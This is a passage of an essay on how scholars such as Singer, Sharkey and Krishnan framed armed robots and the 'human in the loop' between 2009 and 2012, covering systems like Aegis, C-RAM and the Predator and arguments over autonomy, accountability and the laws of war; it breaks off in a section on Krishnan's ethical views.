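# Robot warfare as humans leaving the loop: how scholars and campaigners framed it, 2009–2012

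## What "the loop" meant and which armed robots existed in 2009

Military robots are vehicles and guns that work without a person aboard. Some take every command from a distant operator, and others carry out part of their task by program. The United States began using armed ones in the early 2000s, and by 2009 a few authors were asking how the human role in war would change. Most of them discussed this in terms of a "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting that ends in an attack. *In the Loop?* (2009), by the political scientist P.W. Singer, argued that people had been moving out of that loop since the Second World War. *Killing Made Easy*, by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, argued that armed forces were planning to remove them from it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked instead whether a robot could follow the laws of war better than a soldier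 does.

### From the autopilot to the guided missile

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. In a loop, a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with the desired value, an actuator makes a correction, and the sensor measures again. According to The Conversation's *Killer robots already exist and they've been here a very long time*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleague Julian Bigelow arrived at the "feedback loop" during the Second World War, while working on anti-aircraft fire. They used the gap between an aircraft's predicted and actual paths to correct the next prediction.

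A control system has a human in the loop when a person does one of the jobs in its circuit, such as reading a dial or moving a stick. In *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications*, a report for NASA, Pedelty (1965) classified control systems by whether they had a human in the loop. He also described how engineers removed the human. They built a working system with an operator, worked out what the operator did, and designed machinery to do the same. The machinery replaced the operator if it was precise and reliable enough. Otherwise the operator stayed on with less to do, like a pilot with an autopilot. On this account, the person is in the loop because nobody has yet built a good enough replacement, which is more or less the reverse of what campaigners against armed robots would mean by the phrase 45 years later.

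Smith (1967), in the "Man in the Loop" volume of *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, treated the pilot as a component with measurable properties, including a reaction delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Early pilots kept their aircraft stable, while later ones managed automatic systems. Missiles had developed with no man in the loop, partly because their failures were catastrophic. Smith noted that a pilot who must be able to take over from an automatic system has to monitor it actively the whole time. He estimated that an operator may need as long as 15 to 30 seconds to adapt to how a system responds, which can be fatal in an emergency. Smith was writing about steering, but a soldier who supervises a gun and has to stop it in time faces a similar difficulty.

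In simulation, "man in the loop" meant that a real person sat at the controls while a computer imitated the vehicle. By 1989 the practice was established enough for *Managing Man-in-the-Loop Simulations* (Cox and Sizer, 1989) to advise engineers on how to run such projects. Weapon designers used the phrase for missiles that a person guides over the last stretch. *The Role Of Simulation In The Test And Evaluation* (Henry, 2005), a thesis drawing on Henry's work as a test pilot, describes one such missile, the SLAM ER, which entered service in 2000. The missile navigates to the target area by itself and sends infrared video to an aircraft normally more than 75 nautical miles away, where the pilot corrects the aim point. Here "man in the loop" refers to a guidance method, one part of a weapon meant to be accurate at long range.

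"The loop" also had a moral sense. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes British Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge, who argued in the 2000s that the law of armed conflict expects a human to make the last assessment before an attack, so nobody could take the human out of the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop the phrase, and some of his reasons also apply to the 2009 debate.

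### What a decision to attack consists of

Armed forces break an attack into steps: find, identify, decide, fire and assess. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything that moved on the earth's surface. The service later added "engage" and "assess", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts. The US Air Force's targeting doctrine, *Targeting*, turns these into six phases, which officers colloquially call the kill chain. Sensors detect a possible target. Staff establish what and where it is, and track it. They then choose a weapon, check the restrictions that apply and obtain approval. The crew receive the order and fire, and sensors collect evidence of the result.

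Approval comes late in this sequence, and whoever gives it relies on what other people or machines have already found and identified. Automating the early steps can therefore change the decision even if a person still approves the strike. The steps can also happen quickly. During the Kosovo war of 1999, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force could sometimes redirect a spy plane, analyse its pictures in California, decide on a strike in Italy and pass the data to aircraft near the target in as little as 12 minutes. General John Jumper wanted the time from the order to scan to bombs on the target to be under ten minutes.

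The restrictions that staff check include the laws of war, and two of these rules recur throughout the 2009 literature on robot warfare. One is distinction, which allows attacks only on combatants and military objects. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the listed categories of combatants, and an attacker who is in doubt must treat a person as a civilian.

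Proportionality is the rule that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. An attack that will kill civilians can be proportionate, so the harm has to be weighed against the advantage. The US Air Force gives the example of a power station that serves both an army and a town. There is no set number of civilian deaths that a given advantage justifies.

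### One gun, three arrangements

Suppose an army guards a fence with a machine gun on a tower, using cameras and software that can pick out a human figure. One night, someone climbs over the fence.

With a human in the loop, the software raises an alarm and a soldier in a bunker checks the video to judge whether the figure is an infiltrator or a lost farmer. The gun fires only if the soldier presses a key. With a human on the loop, the gun aims and fires by itself unless the soldier, watching the same video, stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody watches the video, and the gun fires at whatever matches its program until someone switches it off.

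The hardware can be identical in all three cases. If the soldier has fallen asleep, a machine with a human on the loop shoots the figure at the fence, while one with a human in the loop doesn't fire. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, put the same point as a question for designers, whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or waits for an instruction to act. They also distinguish a control loop from an information loop. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, and a soldier who receives the video but has no switch is in the loop only in that weaker sense.

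Engineers choose between the arrangements on practical grounds. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends human approval of every action for tasks with long pauses between decisions, and supervision for tasks in which a human may be too slow. It adds that leaving the human out may suit places where regular communication is impossible. The terms were never used quite consistently, though. The engineer Thomas Sheridan defined "supervisory control" as an arrangement in which people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer runs the control loop. That is close to what military writers came to call "on the loop", yet *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) treats supervisory control as the field to which the human *in* the loop belongs.

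South Korea began developing the SGR-A1, an armed sentry robot, in 2006 for its border with North Korea. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes a robot with low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and a light machine gun with a range of 800 metres. It can call out a warning and recognise raised hands as surrender. It is uncertain whether the robot ever operated with a human merely on the loop. Arkin and several news organisations reported that it could fire by itself, but the maker, Samsung Techwin, denied this and said a person had to act first. Human Rights Watch (2012) captioned a photograph of the robot in line with the company's account. An outside observer cannot settle this by looking at the gun, because the difference may be a software setting.

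The terms also depend on how much the loop covers, which DiNapoli illustrates with a car's adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, but on the loop if it covers only the adjustment of speed and distance. The same problem arises with the officer who switched on the perimeter gun at dusk and marked out its field of fire. If those acts count as part of the decision, there is a human in the loop all night, even when the bunker is empty. The definitions are usable only if the loop covers a single use of force, from the figure appearing at the fence to the shot, and the terms have to be read this way when writers from the period disagree.

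### Distance and delegation

Writers often conflated two changes that were under way at once, the removal of soldiers from the place of the fighting and the transfer of tasks from soldiers to programs. Sharkey opens his chapter with a line of weapons that let people kill from further and further away, from stones and bows to cannon and aerial bombing. He presents the robot as the latest of them, then turns to plans for robots that find their own targets. But killing from further away does not require handing the decision to a program. A tele-operated weapon such as the Predator drone can be thousands of miles from its pilot and still fire only when the pilot decides, while an autonomous gun can stand a hundred metres from the barracks. Sea mines, which armed forces have used since the nineteenth century, delegate the moment of killing with hardly any machinery.

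A general scale of autonomy also does little to show who decides to kill. In *Will the human disappear in future warfare?*, the retired Dutch general Kees Homan distinguishes pre-programmed, supervised and complete autonomy, according to how flexibly a machine can behave without a person. He classes the Predator and its successor, the Reaper, as supervised, because they do many things by themselves although a person still releases the weapons. He classes the Phalanx, a computer-controlled gun on US warships, as pre-programmed, the lowest level, because it follows a narrow program. His scale therefore ranks the Predator above the Phalanx, even though the Phalanx, once activated, selects and engages targets by itself and the Predator does not.

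Remote control leads to delegating control to the machine largely because of money. Dabringer (2010), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, notes that a tele-operated weapon adds the cost of an expensive machine without saving the soldier's wages, and that personnel is typically the largest cost over a system's life. Militaries therefore want one operator to run many machines, which is impossible if the operator has to steer each one by hand.

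### The machines of 2009

The United States went into Iraq in 2003 with a handful of drones and no ground robots. By January 2009, according to Singer, it had over 5,300 drones and roughly 12,000 ground robots. The number of ground robots is uncertain, since Sharkey gives a range of 6,000 to 12,000 for the Middle East, up from 150 in 2004. Dabringer puts the number of drones at 167 in 2001 and over 7,000 in 2010. This growth explains much of the alarm, but most of these machines were unarmed. Ground robots mainly dealt with roadside bombs and checked caves and buildings for insurgents.

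Armed robots made up a much smaller part of the inventory, and nearly all of them were aircraft. The Predator carried two Hellfire missiles. By Sharkey's figures, Predators had flown 250,000 hours by June 2007, flew another 150,000 over Iraq and Afghanistan in the next fourteen months, and passed a million in total in 2010. The larger Reaper arrived in October 2007 and could carry up to fourteen Hellfires or a mixture of missiles and bombs. Within a year, twenty Reapers were flying over the war zones. Air Force crews flew missions from consoles at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, and the CIA ran its own drone strikes.

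All armed drones were then "man in the loop" systems, as Sharkey says, and a person had to decide on each shot. He adds that operators sometimes only had to decide, very quickly, whether to veto the use of force. In this report's terms, a human with a veto is on the loop, so the two statements seem inconsistent. He gives no example of an operator who had only a veto.

There were very few armed robots on the ground. In June 2007 the US Army sent three armed SWORDS robots to Iraq. These tracked machines cost a reported $200,000 each and could carry a machine gun, a heavy rifle or a grenade launcher. They could navigate by satellite, but only a human operator could fire. Homan writes that they patrolled the streets of Baghdad, while Sharkey writes that, as far as anyone could tell, they never saw action. Soldiers had also improvised armed robots of their own. One US unit loaded Claymore mines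 onto the MARCbot, a small wheeled robot for looking under cars, and detonated the mines beside insurgents waiting in alleys.

The weapons that already fired automatically were defensive, and few people thought of them as robots. They included the Phalanx; the Navy's Aegis air-defence system, which had modes that needed no human approval; and C-RAM, which protected bases in Iraq and Afghanistan by shooting down incoming rockets and mortar rounds without a human command. These systems fired mainly at objects moving too fast for an operator to respond in time. So in 2009 humans had little or no part in the firing decisions of these defensive systems, but they still made the decision whenever an American robot attacked people. The dispute was about whether humans would keep that role, and pessimists could quote a US Air Force plan from that year in which people would move from "in" to "on" the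 loop.

### People and dates

Three books published in 2009 framed the debate. Singer's *Wired for War* came out at the start of the year and had the most readers. *Killer Robots*, by the security studies scholar Armin Krishnan, covered the legality and ethics of autonomous weapons. Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* described a design for software that would make a robot follow the rules of war.

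In September 2009 Sharkey met in Sheffield with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, and the four founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Their Mission Statement proposed topics for an international discussion. The circle was small, and Dabringer's volume of interviews, published by the Austrian defence ministry in 2010, included Singer, Krishnan, Arkin and all four ICRAC founders. In September 2010 ICRAC held an expert workshop in Berlin, where a majority of the participants voted for a longer text, the Berlin Statement. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report that defined the human in, on and out of the loop, and from then on the subject was part of a much larger campaign.

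## Singer's Wired for War: people had long been leaving the loop

P.W. Singer published his argument about the loop three times in the first weeks of 2009. He made it at length in the book *Wired for War*, Wilson Quarterly published an excerpt as *Robots at War* (2009), and the Brookings Institution, the Washington think tank where he worked, posted *In the Loop?* on 28 January. Singer had just coordinated the defence policy team of Barack Obama's election campaign. He based much of the argument on interviews with drone pilots, generals, roboticists and human rights lawyers, which he had conducted over several years for the book.

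### A phrase that keeps people calm

Singer starts by asking what happens to the human role in war as armed robots become more capable. He found that officers and specialists avoided the question, either by changing the subject or by speaking in absolutes. Eliot Cohen, a military scholar who had served in George W. Bush's State Department, told him that people would always want humans in the loop. An Air Force captain had written much the same in his service's journal. Noah Shachtman, who edited *Wired* magazine's military reporting, told Singer that the phrase reminded him of the line characters keep repeating in *The Manchurian Candidate*, a film about brainwashed soldiers. Shachtman found the repetition understandable because it reassured people that nobody was building the Terminator. He also thought that armed forces regard shooting as their core skill, so no one in them was eager to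 talk about handing it to machines.

Singer objects that officials offered the assurance that people would stay in the loop as a forecast, without examining it. They did not say what would keep a person in the loop once having one there became inconvenient, or what that person would have to be able to do. He replies that people had been leaving the loop for decades, and that nearly every practical consideration would push them further out.

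### From the bombsight to the warship

Singer's history begins with the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which used height, speed and trajectory to calculate when a B-17 should drop its bombs, a calculation too complex for the crew. Doug Fries, a B-52 navigator in the 1991 Gulf War, wrote that the navigation computer "opened the bomb bay doors and dropped the weapons into the dark."

These examples are weaker than Singer makes them sound. The bombsight and the B-52's computer determined when to release the bombs, but people still chose the targets. If an attack consists of finding, identifying, deciding and firing, the crews had lost only part of the firing.

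Aegis, which the US Navy introduced in the 1980s, is a better case because its four modes leave different amounts of the decision to the computer. In Semi-Automatic, people work with the system to judge when to shoot and at what. In Automatic Special, they set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. In Automatic, the operators still receive the data, but the system works without them. Casualty is for a ship whose crew can no longer take part. According to the Wilson Quarterly version, the computer then behaves as if everyone aboard were dead and does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit.

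People can override Aegis in every mode, but Singer thinks this power often makes little difference. He cites the airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988 and the two allied aircraft that Patriot missile batteries destroyed in 2003, and concludes that the human "in the loop" had held only a veto, which nobody was willing to use against a computer. "Veto" is a loose word for the *Vincennes* case, since by his own account the crew had to authorise the shot. He means that approving a shot because the crew trusts the computer protects people no better than leaving a veto unused.

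Singer also collected evidence that remote video was bringing senior people into decisions they used to leave to others. Presenting *Wired for War* (2009) at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, that February, he described a four-star general who spent two hours watching Predator video of a compound before deciding to strike it. The general then chose the size of the bomb, which is normally a captain's job. He thought he was taking personal responsibility, and that nobody knew the commander's intent better than the commander. So people were leaving the loop where weapons had to fire fast, mostly in defence, while slow strikes on watched targets could involve more people than before.

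### One operator, ten robots

Singer lists the pressures that he expects to give robots more autonomy. One is the wish for more capable machines. The psychologist Robert Epstein told him that this wish contains a paradox, because the armed forces want a robot that can learn and react but, as with soldiers, not one that is too creative. Epstein did not believe that anyone could limit a really capable robot.

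A more concrete motive is to save on personnel by giving each operator several machines. Under the US Army's Future Combat Systems, a $230 billion modernisation programme, two soldiers at identical consoles were to supervise ten ground robots. The Army wanted brigades with 330 unmanned vehicles and 300 manned ones. Such a brigade would need 330 operators at any one time if each unmanned vehicle had its own, but only 66 if the planned ratio applied to all of them.

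Under this plan the robots would still have needed human permission to fire. Singer doubted it would work, because people are bad at controlling several machines at once. He reports that giving an operator two drones instead of one reduces performance by an average of 50%, and he quotes a NATO study that called the goal of one operator for several vehicles "at best, very ambitious". According to a Pentagon-funded report, combat also moves too fast for a commander to control all his units, even when he knows where they are.

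The 50% figure is hard to trace because Singer names no study in either article and does not say what the researchers measured. It may come from Wickens, Dixon and Chang's *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (2003), a University of Illinois report, written under a US Army contract, on operators with two drones. The subject and date fit, but they do not prove that Singer's number came from there. If the figure means that each drone does half as well, an operator with two achieves about as much as an operator with one, and the saving disappears. But if it means only that operators take longer over some tasks, the loss may be tolerable.

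The general finding has better support. Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre had 24 subjects at the US Air Force Academy monitor three and five simulated drones at a time, and reported that they did significantly worse with five. Monitoring several aircraft is a different job from flying two by hand, so there is no single limit on how many drones a person can manage.

Singer expects armies to respond to overload by giving machines more autonomy. They could instead decide that each armed robot needs its own operator, and pay for one. He assumes they won't, and that assumption has held up fairly well. A more recent commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, still argues that NATO countries cannot count on having enough trained people for one operator per machine, and that a single operator should supervise several and coordinate their effects.

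When an operator is overloaded, there is reason to automate the work that overloads him. If that work is steering, software can steer while the operator still decides whether to fire, as the Army planned. But an operator who has not been following a robot's surroundings is poorly placed to judge its request to fire. He can refuse, which wastes the robot's capability, or approve without knowing much about the situation. The pressure to save personnel therefore threatens the quality of human approval before anyone proposes to abolish it.

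### Jamming, speed and the counterpunch

Armies have another reason to make exceptions. If a robot can fire only when a distant operator authorises it, an enemy can stop it from firing by breaking the connection. Officers told Singer that they disliked taking humans out of the loop but needed a backup plan for a robot "fighting blind", with its communications cut. Using a cable does not solve the problem. SWORDS, the armed ground robot that the Army sent to Iraq, could take orders by radio or through a fibre-optic wire, but Singer (2009) remarks in *Military Robots and the Laws of War* that any enemy with a pair of scissors could disable earlier robots that used such wires.

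A robot that loses its link could hold its fire or go home instead of continuing to shoot. The PackBot, a bomb-disposal robot the size of a lawnmower, could already find its own way back to where it had started. The officers feared that under such a rule, a good jammer would take every robot out of the fight at once in a large war. That danger is real, and it would grow as an army came to depend on robots.

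Even when the link is working, a human may not have enough time to respond. C-RAM therefore fired without a human command and, according to the Wilson Quarterly excerpt, shot down 70 per cent of incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An Army colonel quoted in the excerpt expected robots to end up reacting to other robots in a loop too short to include humans.

Snipers raise the same problem over a longer time. One version of the PackBot used lasers and sound detectors to find anyone who shot at it or at nearby troops, and immediately marked the shooter with an infrared beam. A soldier then had to decide whether to fire, and the sniper might escape in the seconds that took. An American officer pointed out to Singer that an army could technically replace the beam with a bullet, since the machine could already aim at the shooter.

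Automatic return fire has an appeal beyond its speed. Shachtman thought that people feel differently "about the counterpunch than the punch", presumably because the target has identified himself by shooting. Gordon Johnson, of the US Joint Forces Command, liked the idea that anyone who shot at American forces would probably be dead before he could drop his weapon and run, and would have risked his life only to hit a machine.

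The comparison with a soldier's self-defence is less apt than it looks. A soldier shoots back at once because he may otherwise die, whereas if a robot waits for its operator, only the robot is at risk, unless there are troops beside it. Singer counts this in the robots' favour in his article on the laws of war. He writes that a soldier who bursts into a dark room has to tell enemies from civilians in a fraction of a second, but a robot can go in first and shoot only at someone who has already shot. The robot can hold its fire because nobody is inside it, and for the same reason it could often wait a few seconds longer for a human answer.

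### How the exceptions add up

If an army allowed all of these exceptions and no others, a robot could fire by itself when it had lost its link to its operator, when someone was shooting at it, or when its operator was too slow or too busy with nine other robots. These conditions are common in battle, and they reinforce one another. An operator with ten robots has less time for each, so more of the shots become too urgent to refer to him, and one jammer can cut him off from the whole group. For most of the day, an official could still truthfully say that humans were in the loop, but their approval would be required mainly in quiet periods, against people who were not shooting back.

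Singer goes further and calls the process a slippery slope, on which each exception makes the next easier to accept. Growing trust in robots contributes to this. John Tirpak, executive editor of *Air Force Magazine*, told him that once robots had a record of finding the right targets and using weapons properly, "machines will be trusted." David Bruemmer, who studied human-robot teams at the Idaho National Laboratory, found that novices trusted robots the most and made the best use of them. He expected future robots to have "dynamic autonomy", which could be increased or reduced. In Singer's account, the amount of autonomy would depend less on any principle about humans in the loop than on how far the robot's human teammates had come to trust it. Nobody would have to decide to remove the human, because successive users would each give robots a little more autonomy.

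Singer's best example of an exception that had already grown comes from the article on the laws of war, where the exception for return fire extends to drones that have not been fired on. He writes that Pentagon lawyers had taken the position that American drones have an inherent right to self-defence, which includes firing first at an anti-aircraft radar that has illuminated them with its beam.

He also found government documents at odds with the official line. Army researchers had reported in 2004 that a "quickdraw" response made armed ground robots much more effective than unarmed ones that had to call for fire from elsewhere. In 2006 a safety group in the Office of the Secretary of Defense discussed letting armed autonomous systems shoot at hostile weapons but not at suspected combatants. The Army asked industry in 2007 for a system capable of fully autonomous engagement, and in 2008 the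 Navy circulated a concept for using armed autonomous systems. He most liked the title of a 2005 Joint Forces Command study, *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop*. These papers show that parts of the Pentagon wanted the option, but armed forces study many weapons that they never field. C-RAM already fired by itself at incoming rockets and mortar rounds, but a human still had to fire the robots that Singer describes for use against people in Iraq, such as SWORDS and the Predator.

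### Adams and "human space"

Singer cites Thomas Adams, a retired Army officer, on where this process would end. Adams had written that the human in the loop was becoming a supervisor who serves "in a fail-safe capacity" in case the system malfunctions. He thought speed, confusion and too much information would soon take the whole process out of "human space", because the coming weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct.

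The idea predates the use of robots in Iraq. Adams (2001) set it out in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, which reprinted it as Adams (2011). He borrowed the term "human space" from the writer Robert J. Bunker for the part of the battlefield that human senses can perceive. By that definition, war began to leave human space when radar let crews fire at ships and aircraft they saw only as green shapes on a screen. Adams followed this change through cruise missiles to the automatic Phalanx gun.

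A radar operator who fires at a green shape has left human space in Bunker's sense, but he still decides whether to fire. Singer doesn't define the phrase, so his readers will probably take it to mean that people are ceasing to make the decisions. Adams did believe that leaving human space would lead to this, as his title shows, but that conclusion also requires that people be unable to direct what they can perceive only through machines. Some of his evidence is irrelevant to whether they can. In 2000 a Senate committee set goals for a third of deep-strike aircraft, and later a third of ground combat vehicles, to operate without people on board, and Adams called this a long step out of human space. But people can still decide when such machines fire, as the Predator's crew in Nevada does.

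The fail-safe supervisor is the more useful of the two ideas. This person sits at the console with full authority but normally does nothing. An official can truthfully say the supervisor is in the loop, even though the machine makes all the ordinary decisions.

### Whether a limit could hold

The pressures Singer describes are real, and together they are good reason to think a mere assurance won't last, but it is much less clear that they rule out any stable limit. Tirpak's point about trust, for instance, assumes that a record in one task is evidence about another. C-RAM earned its record against mortar rounds, which carry no civilians and look like nothing else on radar. The army learns nothing from that record about whether a robot can tell an insurgent from a farmer. A commander may trust a robot to do so anyway because of C-RAM's record, but that would be a mistake in reasoning, and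 a rule could forbid it.

The Pentagon safety group also proposed a stopping point that is not arbitrary: robots could fire automatically at weapons but not at people. Singer presents this as part of the erosion of human control and notes drily that the robots could shoot at tanks and jeeps, just not at the people in them. He is right that the distinction fails when the target has a crew. But it works well enough for an incoming rocket or a drone, and an army that allowed automatic fire at those would not have committed itself to automatic fire at a man with a rifle.

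Singer has shown that a limit needs someone to defend it, because every exception is backed by someone with a practical problem. The overworked operator and the commander with a jammed robot can both explain how the rule hinders them. The civilians the rule might save usually can't be identified in advance, and no one represents them when exceptions are discussed. If the limit is only a phrase that officials repeat, they will grant these exceptions one by one. A treaty or a criminal law would make exceptions harder to get, since a commander who wanted one would have to get the law changed or break it.

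Singer seems to have been of two minds about whether autonomy was inevitable. *In the Loop?* ends with a Special Operations officer who finds autonomous armed robots terrifying and calls them inevitable. Two weeks later, in *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, Singer wrote that governments must either ban such systems soon or start developing legal answers for them. The two articles are consistent only if autonomy was inevitable unless someone intervened. At the Carnegie Council he was more guarded, and said he was reluctant to make long-term projections. He observed that buildings had got rid of their lift operators, although people once said a human would always have to do the job, while roads still had toll collectors whom nobody needed. He expected automation to be similarly uneven in war.

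### Robots with non-lethal weapons and commanders on trial

Singer gave the laws of war and the ethics of robots a chapter each in the book, but the February article is the clearest account of what he wanted. He explains there that military lawyers worried about armed autonomous robots mainly because a man in the loop gives them someone to hold accountable. In 2002 an American F-16 pilot over Afghanistan mistook flashes from Canadian troops on a night exercise for enemy fire and dropped a 500-pound bomb without the permission he needed, killing four of them. The hearings found him guilty of dereliction of duty. A Navy officer asked what would have happened if an autonomous aircraft had done it. The blame might fall on the programmers of the targeting software, the squadron's commander, the senior commander who authorised the aircraft's use, or all of them.

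If governments did decide to use autonomous robots, Singer proposed three principles:

- A robot could use only non-lethal weapons by itself. It might carry lethal ones, but a human would have to authorise their use.
- A robot's right to self-defence should have limits, as a person's does, and should not override other ethical concerns.
- The people who make and operate robots should answer for what the robots do, with criminal prosecution where it is due.

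Singer justified the restriction to non-lethal weapons by arguing that enemies are hard to identify. A programmer can give a robot a checklist to complete before it fires, such as confirming that the object is a T-80 tank inside an authorised zone and that no friendly troops or civilians are within 200 metres. But someone must first decide who counts as an enemy, which Singer considered a judgement call. An enemy may be hiding behind a child or planning an attack he has not yet carried out. Lawyers can argue over such cases for pages, so Singer thought it unreasonable to expect robots to find them easier.

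He wanted a traceable chain of authority from the designer to the commander in the field, partly so that people would take more care before anything went wrong. A commander would be responsible if his orders or the robot's programs contributed to a violation, or if a reasonable person could have guessed that harm would follow. This covers careless commanders and negligent programmers, but it helps less when a robot does something nobody could reasonably have foreseen, which is when the responsibility gap would arise.

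Singer's faith that a man in the loop guarantees accountability is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If operators under pressure tend to accept whatever the computer tells them, a court that punishes the operator may not be punishing the person who made the decision. Requiring a human to authorise lethal fire would help only if the human had the time and information to refuse, and Singer mentions neither in his principles.

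Singer reported little progress from the bodies that might have made new law. People at the International Committee of the Red Cross told him that too much else was going wrong in the world for them to spend time on robots. In Democracy Now!'s interview *Wired for War*, he recounted that two leading staff members at Human Rights Watch had argued over whether the Geneva Conventions or the Prime Directive from *Star Trek* was the better guide. A Pentagon roboticist told him that there was no ethical or legal problem unless a machine repeatedly killed the wrong people, and that even then it was "just a product recall issue."

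Singer returned to the subject in his August 2009 interview for the volume edited by Dabringer. He could find no national legislation on robots in war. The closest was a set of Japanese safety limits on some commercial robots, which began when an organiser worried that a machine might run someone over at a convention. He compared the situation with the submarine in 1914. That summer Arthur Conan Doyle published a story in which submarines blockade Britain. The Royal Navy publicly mocked it, saying that no nation would attack civilian shipping this way and that any officer who did would be shot by his own side. Germany used submarines against civilian shipping in the war that followed.

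The story strongly supports Singer's distrust of official assurances, but it also weakens the case for his remedy. The Navy was relying on a legal limit, which a government at war ignored once it saw an advantage in doing so. Singer concluded that lawmakers should start work before a weapon is in use. He thought they usually waited for the disaster, as they had with atomic bombs, and then spent decades trying to undo it.

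### Readers who agreed and one who wanted more critics

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose book *Moral Machines* asked how engineers could build ethical decisions into software, responded to the excerpt almost at once in a blog post of 1 February, *Robots at War* (2009). They wrote that Singer "reinforces our concern" that talk of keeping humans in the loop did not reflect the growing autonomy of robots with lethal weapons. Most of the post consists of quotations from him, including the one about Adams's fail-safe supervisor, and it adds no new evidence. According to a Princeton Alumni Weekly profile, *warfare under radar*, other scholars disputed whether a revolution of the kind Singer described was under way.

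The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, in American Scientist (2009), was harder on the book. He thought Singer spent the first 180 pages hyping the technology, though he admired the second half and wanted senior Pentagon officials to read the chapter on ethics and law. His main criticism was that Singer was too credulous. Singer had praised the Predator for watching the back of a building in case a "bad guy" ran out while troops went in at the front. Gusterson asked how an operator thousands of miles away could know that the person running was not an innocent, terrified of American soldiers. He cited an estimate by David Kilcullen, an adviser to General David Petraeus, that American drones had killed 14 Taliban and 700 civilians in Pakistan. Human operators fired those missiles, so keeping a person in the loop had not solved the problem of telling civilians from fighters.

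Gusterson also called the book "largely an insider's critique", and compared it to a study of nuclear weapons by someone who had not spoken to the scientists campaigning against them. This matters for the argument about exceptions because most of the people Singer quotes on where the pressures would lead were officers, officials, military scientists or defence journalists. Their belief that autonomy was coming is good evidence of what the armed forces intended to build, but weaker evidence that nobody outside the armed forces could stop it, since hardly any of the people quoted had reason to try.

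## Krishnan's Killer Robots: probably lawful, hard to justify, impossible to ban outright

Armin Krishnan, unlike most of Singer's interviewees, came to the subject from political philosophy, by way of research on private military companies. At first he doubted that robots would be much use against guerrillas. He decided that this hardly mattered, because new technology is so alluring that armed forces may acquire it first and find a purpose for it later. Krishnan's (2009) *Killer Robots*, published in July, was one of the first academic books on autonomous weapons. In its summary, the publisher warns that people will leave the battlefield first and may one day be "largely excluded from the decision cycle" as well.

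The first chapter begins with the CIA's Predator strike on a car in Yemen in November 2002. A pilot flew the drone and fired the missile remotely, so a human was in the loop. Krishnan treats the strike only as an early sign of a kind of war in which humans might no longer be in the loop. He defines a robot as a programmed machine that senses its environment and acts on it, which includes cruise missiles but excludes simple remote-controlled devices.

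Krishnan revisited the argument in a long interview for the volume Dabringer edited. He admitted that he still did not know whether killing enemies without risking any lives of one's own would be a more humane way of waging war or "its ultimate perversion", which was the question that had led him to write the book.

### Why the law permits them

In the interview, Krishnan says he sees no serious legal barrier to weapons that make their own targeting decisions. Machines of the time generally could not tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, but he denies that this makes every use of them unlawful. If a weapon can reliably recognise a tank, an army could lawfully release it against an armoured column crossing uninhabited land, as might have happened in a Soviet attack in the 1980s. Krishnan considers a weapon illegal in itself only if it is inherently incapable of complying with the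 customs of war, so a weapon with even one lawful use passes this test.

Human Rights Watch (2012) drew on Krishnan's book to argue nearly the opposite, quoting his warning that telling a harmless civilian from an armed insurgent might be impossible for any machine, and that insurgents could easily trick a robot by concealing their weapons. That warning is consistent with his view that the robots are probably lawful. A robot may be useless in Baghdad but lawful in an empty desert, in which case the law restricts where a commander can send it. Human Rights Watch judged the weapons by the wars their likely first owners were fighting, against people who often wore no uniform.

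Krishnan also calls it absurd to demand perfect targeting from a machine, given how many civilians had died in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq because of bad human decisions and flawed but legal weapons. He argues that a machine that made fewer mistakes would be progress. Comparing error rates this way is right for a single attack, but it overlooks that a fault in targeting software is present in every robot that runs it, while one soldier's misjudgement affects the people in front of him.

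He adds that more than 40 states were developing autonomous weapons, which suggested to him that they expected to resolve the legal problems. This is weak evidence, because in the book Krishnan gives the same figure for "robotic weapons", a term he also uses for remotely controlled machines. A state could build a remotely controlled drone without expecting an autonomous one to be legal.

Krishnan names the military analyst David Isenberg among the writers who thought customary law already required a human in the loop. Krishnan finds this position reasonable but asks what "in the loop" means and how anyone could establish after an attack that a human had been in it. Like Singer, he expects the human role to shrink to supervision while armies go on claiming that humans are in the loop. He thinks this would also make the rule hard for any court or inspector to apply.

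Krishnan sees mines, which trigger themselves, as a precedent for autonomous weapons. States had outlawed anti-personnel mines but not sea mines or anti-vehicle mines, and nobody had considered the use of automated weapons a war crime in itself.

### Managers of violence

Krishnan thinks the harder questions are ethical, and he proposes to discuss them in terms of fairness. He concedes that fairness is an odd concern, since the laws of war do not require a fair fight and commanders responsible for their soldiers' lives don't want one. But he thinks the people who do the killing, unless they are psychopaths, find it very hard to kill without being at risk themselves. He says Predator operators seem to suffer more stress than combat jet pilots.

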